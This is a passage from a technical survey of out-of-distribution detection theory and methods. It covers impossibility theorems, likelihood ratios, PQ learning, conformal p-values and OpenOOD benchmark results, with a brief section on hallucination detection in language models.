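Another approach is to replace the uniform reference with a more realistic one. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren and colleagues trained a second model of the same type on perturbed versions of the training data. Their score is

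log p_model(x) − log p_background(x).

If both models score smooth images much higher, the increase cancels, and the remainder should reflect features specific to the training data. Other researchers have used a general image compressor or a model trained on a large, varied collection of images as the background.

Each background model makes a different assumption about Q. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that methods that use perturbed training inputs as artificial outliers fail on certain OOD datasets. The theory would predict this, because a likelihood ratio is optimal only when its denominator matches the density of the actual OOD inputs.

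### Every score has a blind spot

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no single score can do better than chance against every Q, even if the learner knows P exactly. The theorem covers any score s(x) computed from a single input, whether by a generative model or a classifier. It requires only that, for a non-negligible range of score values, the score doesn't determine the input.

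We can build a Q that defeats a given score s by drawing a score value from the distribution of s under P, then choosing among the inputs with that score using different probabilities from those under P. Q differs from P, but s has the same distribution under both, so every threshold flags the same share of ID and OOD inputs, and the AUROC is 0.5. For example, a threshold that passes 95% of ID inputs also passes 95% of OOD inputs.

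In one of their examples, P is a standard Gaussian in the plane and the score is its log-density. A sample from Q is a point drawn from P, with the sign of its second coordinate flipped if the two coordinates have opposite signs. The flip doesn't change the point's distance from the origin, so its density under P stays the same. But Q never produces points whose coordinates have opposite signs, which make up half of the draws from P.

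A different score could exploit this by ranking points whose coordinates have opposite signs above the rest, which would give it an AUROC of 0.75 on this Q. But if Q is reflected so that its coordinates always have opposite signs, the same score's AUROC is only 0.25. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores makes sense only after someone has specified which out-distributions matter.

The theorem's proof uses a Q that lies entirely within the support of P. But if the supports are disjoint, the exact density of P is zero on every OOD input and positive on ID inputs, so it separates the two perfectly. The chance-level result therefore can't explain the failure on house numbers if the true distribution of photographs never produces them.

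### Typical sets or estimation error?

There are two main explanations for the high likelihoods of unfamiliar images. According to the typical-set explanation, house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of photographs, but they occupy so little volume that they almost never occur, like points near the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) start from the observation that a model's typical set and its high-density region may not coincide. Their test transforms images so that in-distribution ones look like white noise, and flags any that don't. They take its success as evidence that a failed likelihood test need not mean the model is bad.

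Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the models are wrong, because the typical-set explanation requires P and Q to overlap, in which case no detector can be perfect. They find it more plausible that the supports are disjoint, since nobody would expect any number of draws from the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs to produce a house number. They acknowledge that this assumption can't be tested.

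Even when P and Q overlap, the unavoidable error can be negligible, which weakens the objection about overlap. In the Gaussian example, a Q concentrated near the origin overlaps P, but a test based on distance from the origin can separate them with an error below 10⁻²⁰.

They also show that, when the supports overlap, a wrong model of P can detect better than the true one. For example, a model with density proportional to p/q gives the best possible ranking for that Q. In an experiment, they treated a trained Glow model as the true P and used photographs of celebrities as the OOD data. A second Glow model, trained briefly on 40,000 samples from the first, fitted P less well (3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45 for the true model) but had a higher AUROC (0.98, compared with 0.96). This is surprising but plausible, because an error in the model may help against one Q and hurt against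 another.

Zhang and colleagues' third objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If 100 independent digits are each 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, a typical sequence contains about 75 ones. A typicality test therefore flags the sequence of 100 ones, even though it is about 8 × 10¹¹ times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one typical sequence with the sequence of all ones gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The typical set's small size and high probability are therefore not enough to justify treating everything outside it as OOD.

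They then show that a small estimation error is enough to reproduce the failures. Suppose P is uniform over a million images, Q is uniform over 10,000 different images, and the model mistakenly moves 1% of its probability from the first group to the second. The model then assigns each ID image a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and each OOD image a probability of 10⁻⁶. Every OOD image ranks above every ID image, so the AUROC is 0.

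The model still scores well on standard measures. Its average negative log-likelihood on ID images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255, and 99% of the images it generates are ID. If Q covers only 100 images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to rank them above the ID images, and the negative log-likelihood rises only to 13.8156. A model can therefore assign OOD images higher likelihood than ID images and still almost never generate them.

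This explains the result on photographs only if house numbers occupy a far smaller volume of pixel space than photographs do. Zhang and colleagues consider this plausible because there are many more ways to arrange pixels into a texture than into a smooth surface. The usual training objective, maximum likelihood, also contributes because it penalises a model heavily for giving too little density to a training image, but only slightly for assigning some probability elsewhere.

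In another experiment, they trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on images of clothing. Using its likelihood to tell clothing from handwritten digits gave an AUROC of 0.097, far worse than guessing. When they also trained it to give digits a low likelihood, the AUROC rose to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The network can therefore represent a good detector for this pair, but finding it required examples of the OOD data.

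That result is compatible with both explanations. If digits had a high true density in a tiny region, lowering the model's density there would also barely worsen its fit. The ID sample doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because a region with a probability of one in a million has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 50,000 training images. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that its true probability is zero.

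Le Lan and Dinh question the assumption of disjoint supports, since adding slight Gaussian noise to the images would make their densities positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues' explanation seems more natural for images of house numbers, but the evidence doesn't rule out the other explanation. The two explanations also lead to similar tests in practice. If a model gives OOD images too high a density, a typicality test can detect them whether or not the typical set has special importance.

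### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise in many small steps. One way to use them for detection is to add noise to an input, let the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. A model trained on photographs should restore photographs well and other images badly.

The Gaussian example shows that a denoiser can restore an atypical input better than the data it was trained on. Let P be a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, and add independent noise with a variance of 1 to each coordinate. The denoiser with the lowest average squared error halves the noisy input. The squared distance between the restored and original inputs averages 500 for a typical sample from P, but 250 for an input at the origin. A detector that flags large errors would therefore accept the input at the origin, even if the model were perfectly trained.

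A two-sided test would catch this case, as the typicality test does for densities. More elaborate scores can combine errors at several noise levels or track an input through the whole denoising process. But each is still a score for a single input, so Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies to it as well. A better image generator estimates P more accurately but adds no information about Q.

### When a density model comes with a guarantee

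The impossibility theorems apply to generative models because they cover every algorithm that learns from ID data alone. If two domains have the same in-distribution P but different out-distributions, the model is the same in both.

Density estimation can still satisfy the conditions under which detection is learnable. One such condition limits how concentrated Q can be. If the density of Q relative to µ is at most b, then

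OOD risk ≤ b · µ(h accepts x).

For example, if a detector accepts only a millionth of µ and b is 1,000, its OOD risk is at most 0.1%. The learner can estimate the ID risk on fresh ID examples and the accepted share of µ by calculation or sampling, so it only has to assume a value for b. Fang and colleagues assume a limit of this kind among the density limits in one of their positive results.

This guarantee is useless for images when µ is uniform. If Q produces only the smooth images described earlier, its density relative to µ must exceed 10⁹⁰⁰ somewhere, so the bound on the OOD risk is meaningless unless the detector accepts almost nothing. A more realistic µ could greatly lower b, but only if the user knows roughly what kind of images to expect.

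The other approach assumes that the supports are disjoint and P has a smooth density. Garov and Chaudhuri's cell-counting learner for this case effectively thresholds a histogram. A deep generative model could replace the histogram, but it would need a guarantee that its estimated density is low wherever the true density is low. A good average likelihood doesn't guarantee this, as the example with a million images shows.

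## Extra data or a weaker guarantee

The impossibility theorems apply to a learner that sees only ID data and must keep both the ID risk and the OOD risk close to their best values. Many users can drop one of these conditions. Unlabelled inputs from where the detector will run contain information about Q. Some users need only a weaker guarantee, such as a limit on false alarms or correct labels for the inputs the system accepts.

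### Learning from unlabelled test inputs

Suppose the learner has an ID sample and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, of which an unknown share α comes from Q. Let m be the density of this mixture. Dividing it by the density of P gives

m(x)/p(x) = (1 − α) + α·q(x)/p(x).

If α is above zero, this ratio rises with q/p, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on either ratio therefore catches as many OOD inputs as possible for any given false-alarm rate.

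The learner can estimate the ranking by training an ordinary classifier to tell the ID sample from the test batch. If the two samples are equally large, the ideal classifier gives x probability m/(m + p) of coming from the test batch, which also rises with q/p. Blanchard, Lee and Scott studied this setting in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010). Scott and Blanchard also studied it in *Novelty Detection*, where they argued that the resulting detectors are optimal whatever the distribution of the novelties.

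The ratio m/p still ranks points correctly when P and Q overlap. In the earlier interval example, with P uniform on [0, 1], Q uniform on [0.5, 1.5] and α = 0.1, the ratio is 0.9 below 0.5, 1.0 in the overlap and infinite above 1. But minimising the α-risk requires knowing α, because the best detector accepts x when m/p is below 2(1 − α).

The batch also helps in the earlier example with inputs a and b, where P produces each half the time and Q always produces the same one. A learner can't tell from ID data which input to flag. But if half the test inputs are OOD, the one to flag makes up 75% of the batch on average, and a learner that flags the more common input in a batch of nine is wrong less than 5% of the time. If only 1% are OOD (α = 0.01), that share falls to 50.5%, and the learner needs about 27,000 test inputs to be equally reliable.

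### Guaranteeing a detection rate

In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) use a test batch to choose a threshold for an existing anomaly score. Their motivating example is a classifier that recognises certain freshwater insects. New samples will contain other species, and biologists may have a reasonable estimate of how many.

Higher scores mean more unusual inputs. Let F₀(t), F_m(t) and F_a(t) be the shares of ID inputs, test inputs and OOD inputs that score at most t. Since F_m = (1 − α)F₀ + αF_a,

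F_a(t) = [F_m(t) − (1 − α)F₀(t)] / α.

The learner can estimate everything on the right if it knows α. For example, suppose α is 0.1, and 60% of test inputs and 66% of ID inputs score below some threshold. Then (0.60 − 0.9 × 0.66)/0.1 = 0.06, so the threshold misses 6% of OOD inputs. The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is at most q, a limit the user chooses.

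Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. In the same example, an error of one percentage point in F_m changes the estimated miss rate by ten points. Liu and colleagues prove that the true miss rate is at most q + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the ID sample and the test batch each contain more than

n = ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε²) · ((2 − α)/α)²

inputs. With ε and δ both at 5%, that is about 7,900 inputs when α is 0.5, about 315,000 when it is 0.1, and about 35 million when it is 0.01.

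This guarantee holds for any score with continuous distributions, even one that doesn't separate OOD inputs from ID inputs. With such a score, the algorithm still catches 95% of OOD inputs, but it also flags about 95% of ID inputs. The threshold remains valid if the OOD share changes later, as long as Q stays the same. The guarantee is consistent with the overlap theorem because the algorithm is designed to reach a fixed detection rate, not to minimise the α-risk.

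An upper bound on α is enough if OOD inputs don't tend to score lower than ID inputs. Overestimating α then lowers the threshold, which catches more OOD inputs but causes more false alarms. The condition on scores would fail for the flow models that gave house numbers a higher density than photographs.

A loose bound on α can greatly increase false alarms. In tests on six standard datasets, Liu and colleagues overstated α by 0.002 to 0.01. The detection rate rose by one to five percentage points, but the false-alarm rate rose by one to 34 points.

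They believe that a tight upper bound on α can be estimated from data, but leave this as an open problem. It would require some assumption about Q, because the same two samples could also have come from α = 1 and a Q equal to the whole mixture. The data alone therefore cannot rule out any value of α above the true one.

In simulations with nine-dimensional Gaussian data, the guarantee was pessimistic for large samples, and the method was unreliable for small ones. When the target detection rate was 98% and α was 0.01, the average detection rate was 71% with 100 inputs in each sample and 93% with 10,000. Liu and colleagues also warn that the guarantee is meaningless against an adversary, who can change Q after the learner has set the threshold.

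### Filtering outliers with a neural network

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for neural networks called SAL, for "separate and learn". SAL first picks out likely outliers from the unlabelled batch, then trains a detector to separate them from the ID data.

The filter starts from a classifier trained on labelled ID data. For each unlabelled input, it takes the classifier's prediction as the label and computes the gradient of the loss, a vector that describes how changing each weight would change the loss. It subtracts the average gradient of the ID data from each of these gradients and finds the direction along which the resulting vectors are longest overall (the top singular vector). An input's score is the squared length of its vector along that direction. The filter marks inputs as candidate outliers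 if they score above a threshold, such as the one that 95% of ID inputs fall below.

Du and colleagues bound the risk of the final detector, here the sum of its average losses on P and Q. Leaving out terms that vanish with more data, the bound is

best risk + 3.5Lδ/(1 − δ) + 9(1 − π)Lβ·R*/(π(1 − δ)T).

Here π is the share of outliers in the batch, R* the lowest ID loss of any classifier in the class, L the largest possible detection loss, β a measure of how fast gradients can change, and T the filter's threshold. The term δ is the main term in the bound on the share of outliers that the filter misses, and δ is zero if the unlabelled data differ enough from the ID data, by a measure the theorem specifies.

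More data don't remove the last term. When π is 0.1, the factor 9(1 − π)/π is 81, so the bound isn't very informative unless some classifier fits the ID data almost perfectly. Du and colleagues expect R* to be close to zero in practice. The omitted terms also depend on the number of weights, which in modern networks often exceeds the number of training images. The theorem explains why filtering can work, but it probably doesn't give a useful numerical bound for the networks in their experiments.

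Those experiments used CIFAR-100 as ID data. Half of its 50,000 images were used for training, and the other half supplied the ID images for the unlabelled batch, which was 10% OOD. The table gives the FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images.

| Method | Data besides the ID training set | Average over five OOD datasets | Places365 (scenes) |
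|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | None | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Energy score | None | 72.1% | 80.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, with contrastive training | None | 46.4% | 68.3% |
| Outlier exposure | Unlabelled batch | 18.9% | 60.2% |
| WOODS | Unlabelled batch | 7.8% | 29.6% |
| SAL | Unlabelled batch | 1.9% | 3.5% |

WOODS is an earlier method for unlabelled mixtures. Outlier exposure normally uses a separate collection of outliers, but in this comparison it had to use the same mixed batch as the other methods.

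These are large improvements, but each batch contained images from the same OOD dataset as the test, so the learner had examples from the right Q. The results give little evidence about what happens when a new kind of input appears after training.

With textures as the OOD data, the filter missed 30% of the outliers and wrongly selected 3.7% of the ID images. In a batch with 10% outliers, about a third of the candidates would be ID images. The final detector still let through only 5.7% of the textures. The density-ratio argument makes this less surprising, since mixing in ID images drawn at random from P wouldn't change the ideal ranking. But the filter's mistakes aren't a random sample from P, so the argument doesn't apply exactly.

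### Outliers from other sources

A learner often has no test batch before deployment. In outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and co-authors introduced in 2019, the learner uses another collection of images as example outliers. It trains the classifier to label ID images correctly and to make low-confidence predictions on the outliers. A related method trains the classifier to assign high energy to the outliers.

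Suppose the outliers come from a distribution µ, which plays the same role as the reference distribution in density level estimation. For inputs from Q,

OOD risk ≤ µ(h accepts) + max over h′ in H of [Q(h′ accepts) − µ(h′ accepts)].

The learner can estimate the first term. The second depends on Q, and nothing in the training data bounds it.

The second term can be small even if the outliers don't look like Q. Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and µ uniform on [4, 5], and let H contain the detectors that accept everything up to some threshold. A learner that separates the two samples might set its threshold at 2.5. If Q is uniform on [8, 9], it shares no point with µ, but any detector in H that accepts some of Q also accepts all of µ, so the second term is zero. The learned detector flags all of Q. If Q is instead uniform on [1.2, 1.8], or contains only negative numbers, the learned detector accepts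 all of it.

A neural network can represent many more detectors than these, including some that flag µ and accept Q. This bound doesn't determine whether training finds one of them, so that has to be tested by experiment.

Synthetic outliers have the same limitation. A program that perturbs ID images, or generates points near the edge of the ID data, uses only ID data and random numbers, so the impossibility theorems still apply. They also apply when the designer picks a fixed set of real outliers without knowing Q. That choice reflects a guess about Q, which may be a good one, but it doesn't provide evidence about Q as a test batch does.

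### Negative examples and hallucinations

Negative examples play a similar role in a theory of hallucinations, the false or nonsensical statements that language models sometimes make. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) treat the correct statements as an unknown "language", one of a collection of possible sets of statements. They prove that detecting hallucinations is equivalent to identifying this language from examples. For most collections, detection is impossible if the detector learns only from correct statements.

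A classic example from language identification shows the difficulty. Suppose the possible languages are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, along with the set of all positive whole numbers. The learner sees one example after another and must eventually settle on the right set. If it keeps seeing only the numbers up to k, it must at some point guess {1, …, k}, since that may be the answer. But the true language could be the set of all positive whole numbers, with k + 1 appearing just after that guess. This can happen again at every k, so the learner may keep changing its guess forever.

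Karbasi and colleagues show that detection is possible for every countable collection if the detector also learns from incorrect statements that experts have labelled. The detector can list the possible languages and choose the first one that fits all the labelled examples so far. If every statement eventually appears with its label, each wrong language listed before the right one will at some point conflict with an example.

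This supports the idea that the lack of negative examples is the main obstacle, but it doesn't show that a modest number of them is enough. In the argument, the learner has unlimited time and the examples must eventually cover everything. A collection of outlier images covers only a small part of what could appear.

### Correct labels instead of detection

Some users don't need to know where an input came from, as long as the classifier labels it correctly. *PQ learning* makes this the goal. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced it for yes/no classification. The learner gets labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q, which here is the distribution of all test inputs, familiar and unfamiliar. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and rejects everything else. For a small ε, two conditions must hold with high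 probability:

- At most a fraction ε of inputs from Q are both accepted and mislabelled.
- At most a fraction ε of inputs from P are rejected.

P and Q can be any two distributions. The main assumption is that one rule f, from a known class C of finite VC dimension, correctly labels examples from both. This is reasonable for a question like "is this lung scan abnormal?", which has an answer for any scan. It is less reasonable when a classifier for ten kinds of object is given an image of a house number, because none of its labels is correct.

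The second condition concerns P because no learner can limit rejections on Q in general. If Q lies far from the training data, rejecting all of it may be the only safe choice. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the rejection rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set. This bound is useful when P and Q are similar but trivial when their supports are disjoint.

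Their algorithm, *Rejectron*, works as follows:

1. Train h on the labelled examples by ERM.
2. Look for another rule c in C that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the accepted inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a fraction ε of the test batch. If there were more, the true rule f would be a candidate for c, since it also agrees with h on the training examples, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Few ID inputs are lost, because the rejected regions contain no training examples and a VC argument shows that such regions have low probability under P.

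Suppose that C contains the rules that label inputs "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it. The training examples are 2 and 5, labelled "yes", and 0 and 9, labelled "no", and h labels inputs from 2 to 5 "yes". Many test inputs are close to 7, and many others are close to 100. The interval from 2 to 8 also fits the training data but disagrees with h at 7, so Rejectron rejects the inputs near 7. It accepts 100 because every interval that fits the training data excludes it. But an OOD detector should flag 100, which is much further from the training data than 7 is.

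The impossibility theorems don't apply to PQ learning because accepting an OOD input is an error there only if the predicted label is wrong, whereas in OOD detection it is always an error. An input in an overlap between P and Q has the same correct label whichever distribution it came from, so accepting it with that label is correct in both cases.

The test batch is still necessary. If all training examples in the interval problem are labeled "no", a "yes" interval could lie in any gap between them, and rejecting every gap would reject nearly everything. With a test batch, the learner only has to reject gaps that contain many test inputs. The "yes" interval fits inside a single gap, so if that gap contains few test inputs, accepting them causes few errors. For the same reason, Rejectron could detect a dense cluster of COVID scans even if each scan looks normal to a classifier trained on older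 scans.

With n labelled examples, n test inputs and a VC dimension of d, the guarantee is that with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate on Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on P at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals, d is 2. With a million examples of each kind and δ = 5%, the bounds are about 3.1% and 1.5%. In ordinary classification, the error can shrink in proportion to d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate of √(d/n) is unavoidable here for some classes, even with unlimited test inputs.

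They also warn that if the training photographs show mostly light-skinned people, a classifier could reject dark-skinned people far more often. In such a case, they advise against using PQ learning and recommend collecting more diverse data.

Rejectron can be hard to run because step 2 requires ERM on contradictory labels, and for many classes no fast algorithm for this is known. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces this step with an easier one. Its algorithm separates the inputs that h labels "yes" from those it labels "no". Within each group, it trains classifiers to pick out test inputs but almost no training inputs, and it rejects the inputs they pick out.

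They also proved that PQ learning is exactly as hard as learning with one-sided noise, where only one of the two labels is unreliable. PQ learning seems to be harder than ordinary learning. Conjunctions, which are rules such as "A and B and not C", are easy to learn when the test data come from P, but a method for PQ learning them would solve a long-standing open problem.

### Testing the whole batch

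Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the whole test set. If it accepts, its classifier must have low error on the test distribution. It must also accept, with high probability, when the test inputs come from P. The test distribution can be anything, but P must be of a known type, such as a standard Gaussian.

Their general method compares moments, which are averages of products such as x₁² or x₁x₂, up to some degree k. The learner rejects if the moments of the test batch differ noticeably from those of P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. The method works if two polynomials of degree k enclose the true rule from above and below, and the average squared gap between them is small under P. The squared gap is a polynomial, so matching enough moments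 keeps its average small on the test data too.

The method is fast for several common classes, including small decision trees, but some rules are much harder to learn this way than ordinarily. One example is the class of yes/no rules that can only switch from "no" to "yes" as the inputs increase. Known algorithms for ordinary learning of these rules take time that grows roughly as 2^√d, where d is now the number of inputs. Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner of the kind they study needs time exponential in d itself.

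A learner that rejects the whole batch also doesn't identify the inputs responsible, and it may reject because of a change that doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. *Tolerant* versions of the problem require the learner to accept whenever the test distribution is close to P.

Later work applied these methods to individual inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives positive results for PQ learning when P has a known form. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) showed that the average gap between the enclosing polynomials can replace the average squared gap, a weaker requirement. Their algorithm considers the inputs that the classifier labels "yes" and those it labels "no" separately, looking for a polynomial whose average is much larger over the test inputs than over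 the training inputs. It then rejects the inputs where that polynomial is large, and repeats.

For rules such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)", with uniformly random training inputs, this reduces the running time from d^(√s) to d^(log² s), up to constants and smaller factors, where s is the size of the rule. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also allow the correct labels to change between training and test. The error bound rises with this change, since unlabelled inputs can't reveal it. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of actions, where a system that imitates an expert has to decide when to stop acting.

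### Limiting false alarms

The ID risk alone is easy to control without any OOD data. Take any score that is higher for more familiar inputs, and compute it on n ID inputs that played no part in building it. These are the calibration scores s₁, …, s_n. For a new input with score s, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at most s) / (n + 1).

A small conformal p-value means that few calibration inputs look as unfamiliar as the new one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies the use of these p-values for detecting outliers.

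With n = 999, the detector flags an input if p is at most 0.05, which happens when at most 49 calibration scores are less than or equal to the input's score. If the new input comes from P, its score and the 999 calibration scores are 1,000 independent draws from one distribution. Without ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and the detector flags it only if it is among the lowest 50. The probability of a false alarm is therefore exactly 50/1,000, or 5%, and ties can only lower it.

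The argument assumes nothing about P or the score, and it holds for a finite sample. The inputs don't have to be independent as long as they are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. *ConfHit* (2026) notes this when using these p-values to design new objects with generative models. A new camera or a different group of patients can break exchangeability.

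The guarantee doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses. If the score is a random number, the detector flags 5% of OOD inputs, the same share as for ID inputs. If OOD inputs score higher than ID inputs, as images of house numbers did under the flow models, it may flag almost none. Zhang and colleagues' chance-level result implies that even a good score has this weakness for some Q.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 scores, a particular detector's false-alarm rate usually falls between about 3.7% and 6.4%. Bates and colleagues therefore construct p-values with a guarantee for the user's own detector. For a single threshold, a stricter cutoff gives a similar guarantee. If the detector flags an input only when at most 38 calibration scores are as low as the input's score, its false-alarm rate is 5% or less for at least 95% of calibration sets.

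Even when the false-alarm rate is low, most alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test inputs are OOD, and the detector catches all of them. At a level of 5%, it also flags about 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so 83% of its alarms are false. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, keeps this rate below a chosen limit by lowering the cutoff for p when there are few small p-values. The p-values here aren't independent, because they all use the same calibration scores, but Bates and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) applies similar ideas to hallucinations.

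This control requires a larger calibration set. With 999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. With 10,000 inputs and a 10% limit on false discoveries, the procedure flags inputs at that value only if there are at least 100 of them. If 100 inputs are OOD and all score below every calibration input, about ten ID inputs will too, and the procedure flags all 110. If only 60 inputs are OOD, about 70 have the minimum p-value and the procedure flags nothing. With 9,999 calibration scores, it would flag those 60 and about six ID inputs.

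## What benchmark performance shows

Detectors do well on many standard test sets even though no detector works for every out-distribution. This is possible because a benchmark averages results over a few pairs (P, Q), while the theorems concern the worst pair in a large domain space. For example, a detector can reach an AUROC of 95% on the eight out-distributions in a benchmark and 50% on one outside it.

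### Why there is no contradiction

A benchmark is a very small domain space, and a learner can succeed on it without being useful elsewhere. The learner could recognise the training set, look up the test sets paired with it, and return a detector prepared for them. The learner for finitely many in-distributions works in roughly this way.

Nobody builds a detector like this on purpose, but researchers choose methods and settings after seeing how they perform on the usual test sets. Some protocols go further, such as the one in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which tunes detector settings on a validation set that contains both ID and OOD images. The theorems assume that the learner has no such information about Q.

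Benchmarks also leave out the difficulty of an unknown OOD share α, because neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on it.

Whether detection is formally learnable has little bearing on a benchmark score. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors based on fully connected networks, detection is learnable across all domains with disjoint supports if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. CIFAR-10 meets this condition because its pixels take whole-number values, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. A learner could accept only the images it has seen. If each possible image counts as one cell in the earlier bound M/(eN), this learner may need more than 10⁷³⁹⁹ examples to bring its ID risk down to 1%, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With real-valued pixels, the same theorem would make detection unlearnable, though it's hard to see why any detector's score would change.

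### Scores on near-OOD and far-OOD test sets

The usual benchmark for images is OpenOOD, whose current version Zhang, Yang and colleagues present in *OpenOOD v1.5*. It has a public leaderboard, and recent papers such as *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) take comparison figures from it. OpenOOD divides its test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how much they resemble the ID data, rather than by any measured distance τ.

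*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 23 detectors on OpenOOD and two newer benchmarks, one medical and one industrial. It also adds "extreme" test sets that have nothing in common with the ID data. The table shows four of the detectors on a small network, ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Each entry gives the AUROC and then the FPR95, in percent.

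| OOD images | Group | Energy | Nearest neighbours | FeatNorm | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 86.2 / 51.2 | 89.9 / 50.9 | 83.4 / 67.9 | 88.4 / 53.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Near | 88.7 / 44.4 | 91.7 / 45.5 | 87.6 / 58.4 | 89.9 / 50.7 |
| Scenes (Places365) | Far | 89.5 / 41.7 | 92.1 / 42.8 | 89.1 / 54.1 | 90.1 / 48.9 |
| Textures | Far | 89.4 / 43.6 | 93.4 / 40.7 | 95.0 / 24.5 | 96.7 / 18.6 |
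| House numbers | Far | 91.3 / 40.9 | 92.8 / 47.9 | 98.8 / 6.4 | 95.8 / 25.7 |
| Handwritten digits | Far | 94.3 / 27.1 | 94.6 / 34.8 | 99.4 / 2.1 | 97.9 / 12.5 |
| Tissue slides | Extreme | 89.5 / 48.1 | 91.7 / 55.1 | 98.3 / 9.4 | 98.4 / 9.1 |
| Industrial images | Extreme | 78.4 / 61.3 | 89.2 / 59.0 | 99.5 / 2.5 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

FeatNorm scores an image by the size of its features in one layer. It chooses that layer using scrambled ID images as artificial outliers. Krumpl and colleagues' method, PRISM, joins features from early, middle and late layers into one vector and finds the 512 directions in which the training data vary most. Its score multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them.

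Far-OOD images are easier to detect on average. PRISM's FPR95 is 52% on the near-OOD sets and 26% on the far-OOD sets. The gap is smaller for nearest neighbours, whose FPR95 is 48% on the near-OOD sets and 42% on the far-OOD sets. Progress since 2020 has been uneven. The energy score's FPR95 on images of house numbers was 35.6% in the experiments that introduced it, and it is 40.9% here with a different network.

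Larger networks trained on more data show the same pattern. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector based on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The detector also uses "negative texts", which describe things outside the known classes. Its results on OpenOOD include:

| ID data | Near-OOD set | AUROC / FPR95 | Far-OOD set | AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
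| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.8 / 37.3 | Handwritten digits | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 84.2 / 60.1 | Handwritten digits | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO | 84.2 / 60.9 | Textures | 96.7 / 18.2 |

SSB-Hard is the hardest near-OOD set in OpenOOD for ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With a ResNet-50 network, PRISM has an AUROC of 68.8% and an FPR95 of 82.7% on SSB-Hard. A relative version of the Mahalanobis distance does better, with an AUROC of 75.5% and an FPR95 of 70.8%, but it still accepts most of the OOD images when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ImageNet images.

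### Do distance and overlap explain the difference?

The direction of the difference is consistent with the far-OOD theorem, but the details fit less well. Places365 belongs to the far group, yet nearest neighbours and PRISM detect it only about as well as Tiny ImageNet. The energy score does worse on industrial images than on any other set in the table, although these are the least related to CIFAR-10. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, the energy score rated inputs as more familiar the further they were from both classes, which shows how this can happen.

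The nearest-neighbour detector, which does measure distance, also performs slightly worse on industrial images than on CIFAR-100. The industrial images look nothing like the training photographs to a person, but the network evidently doesn't map them far from its training features. The theorem would require a gap in the features, which the labels "near" and "far" don't guarantee.

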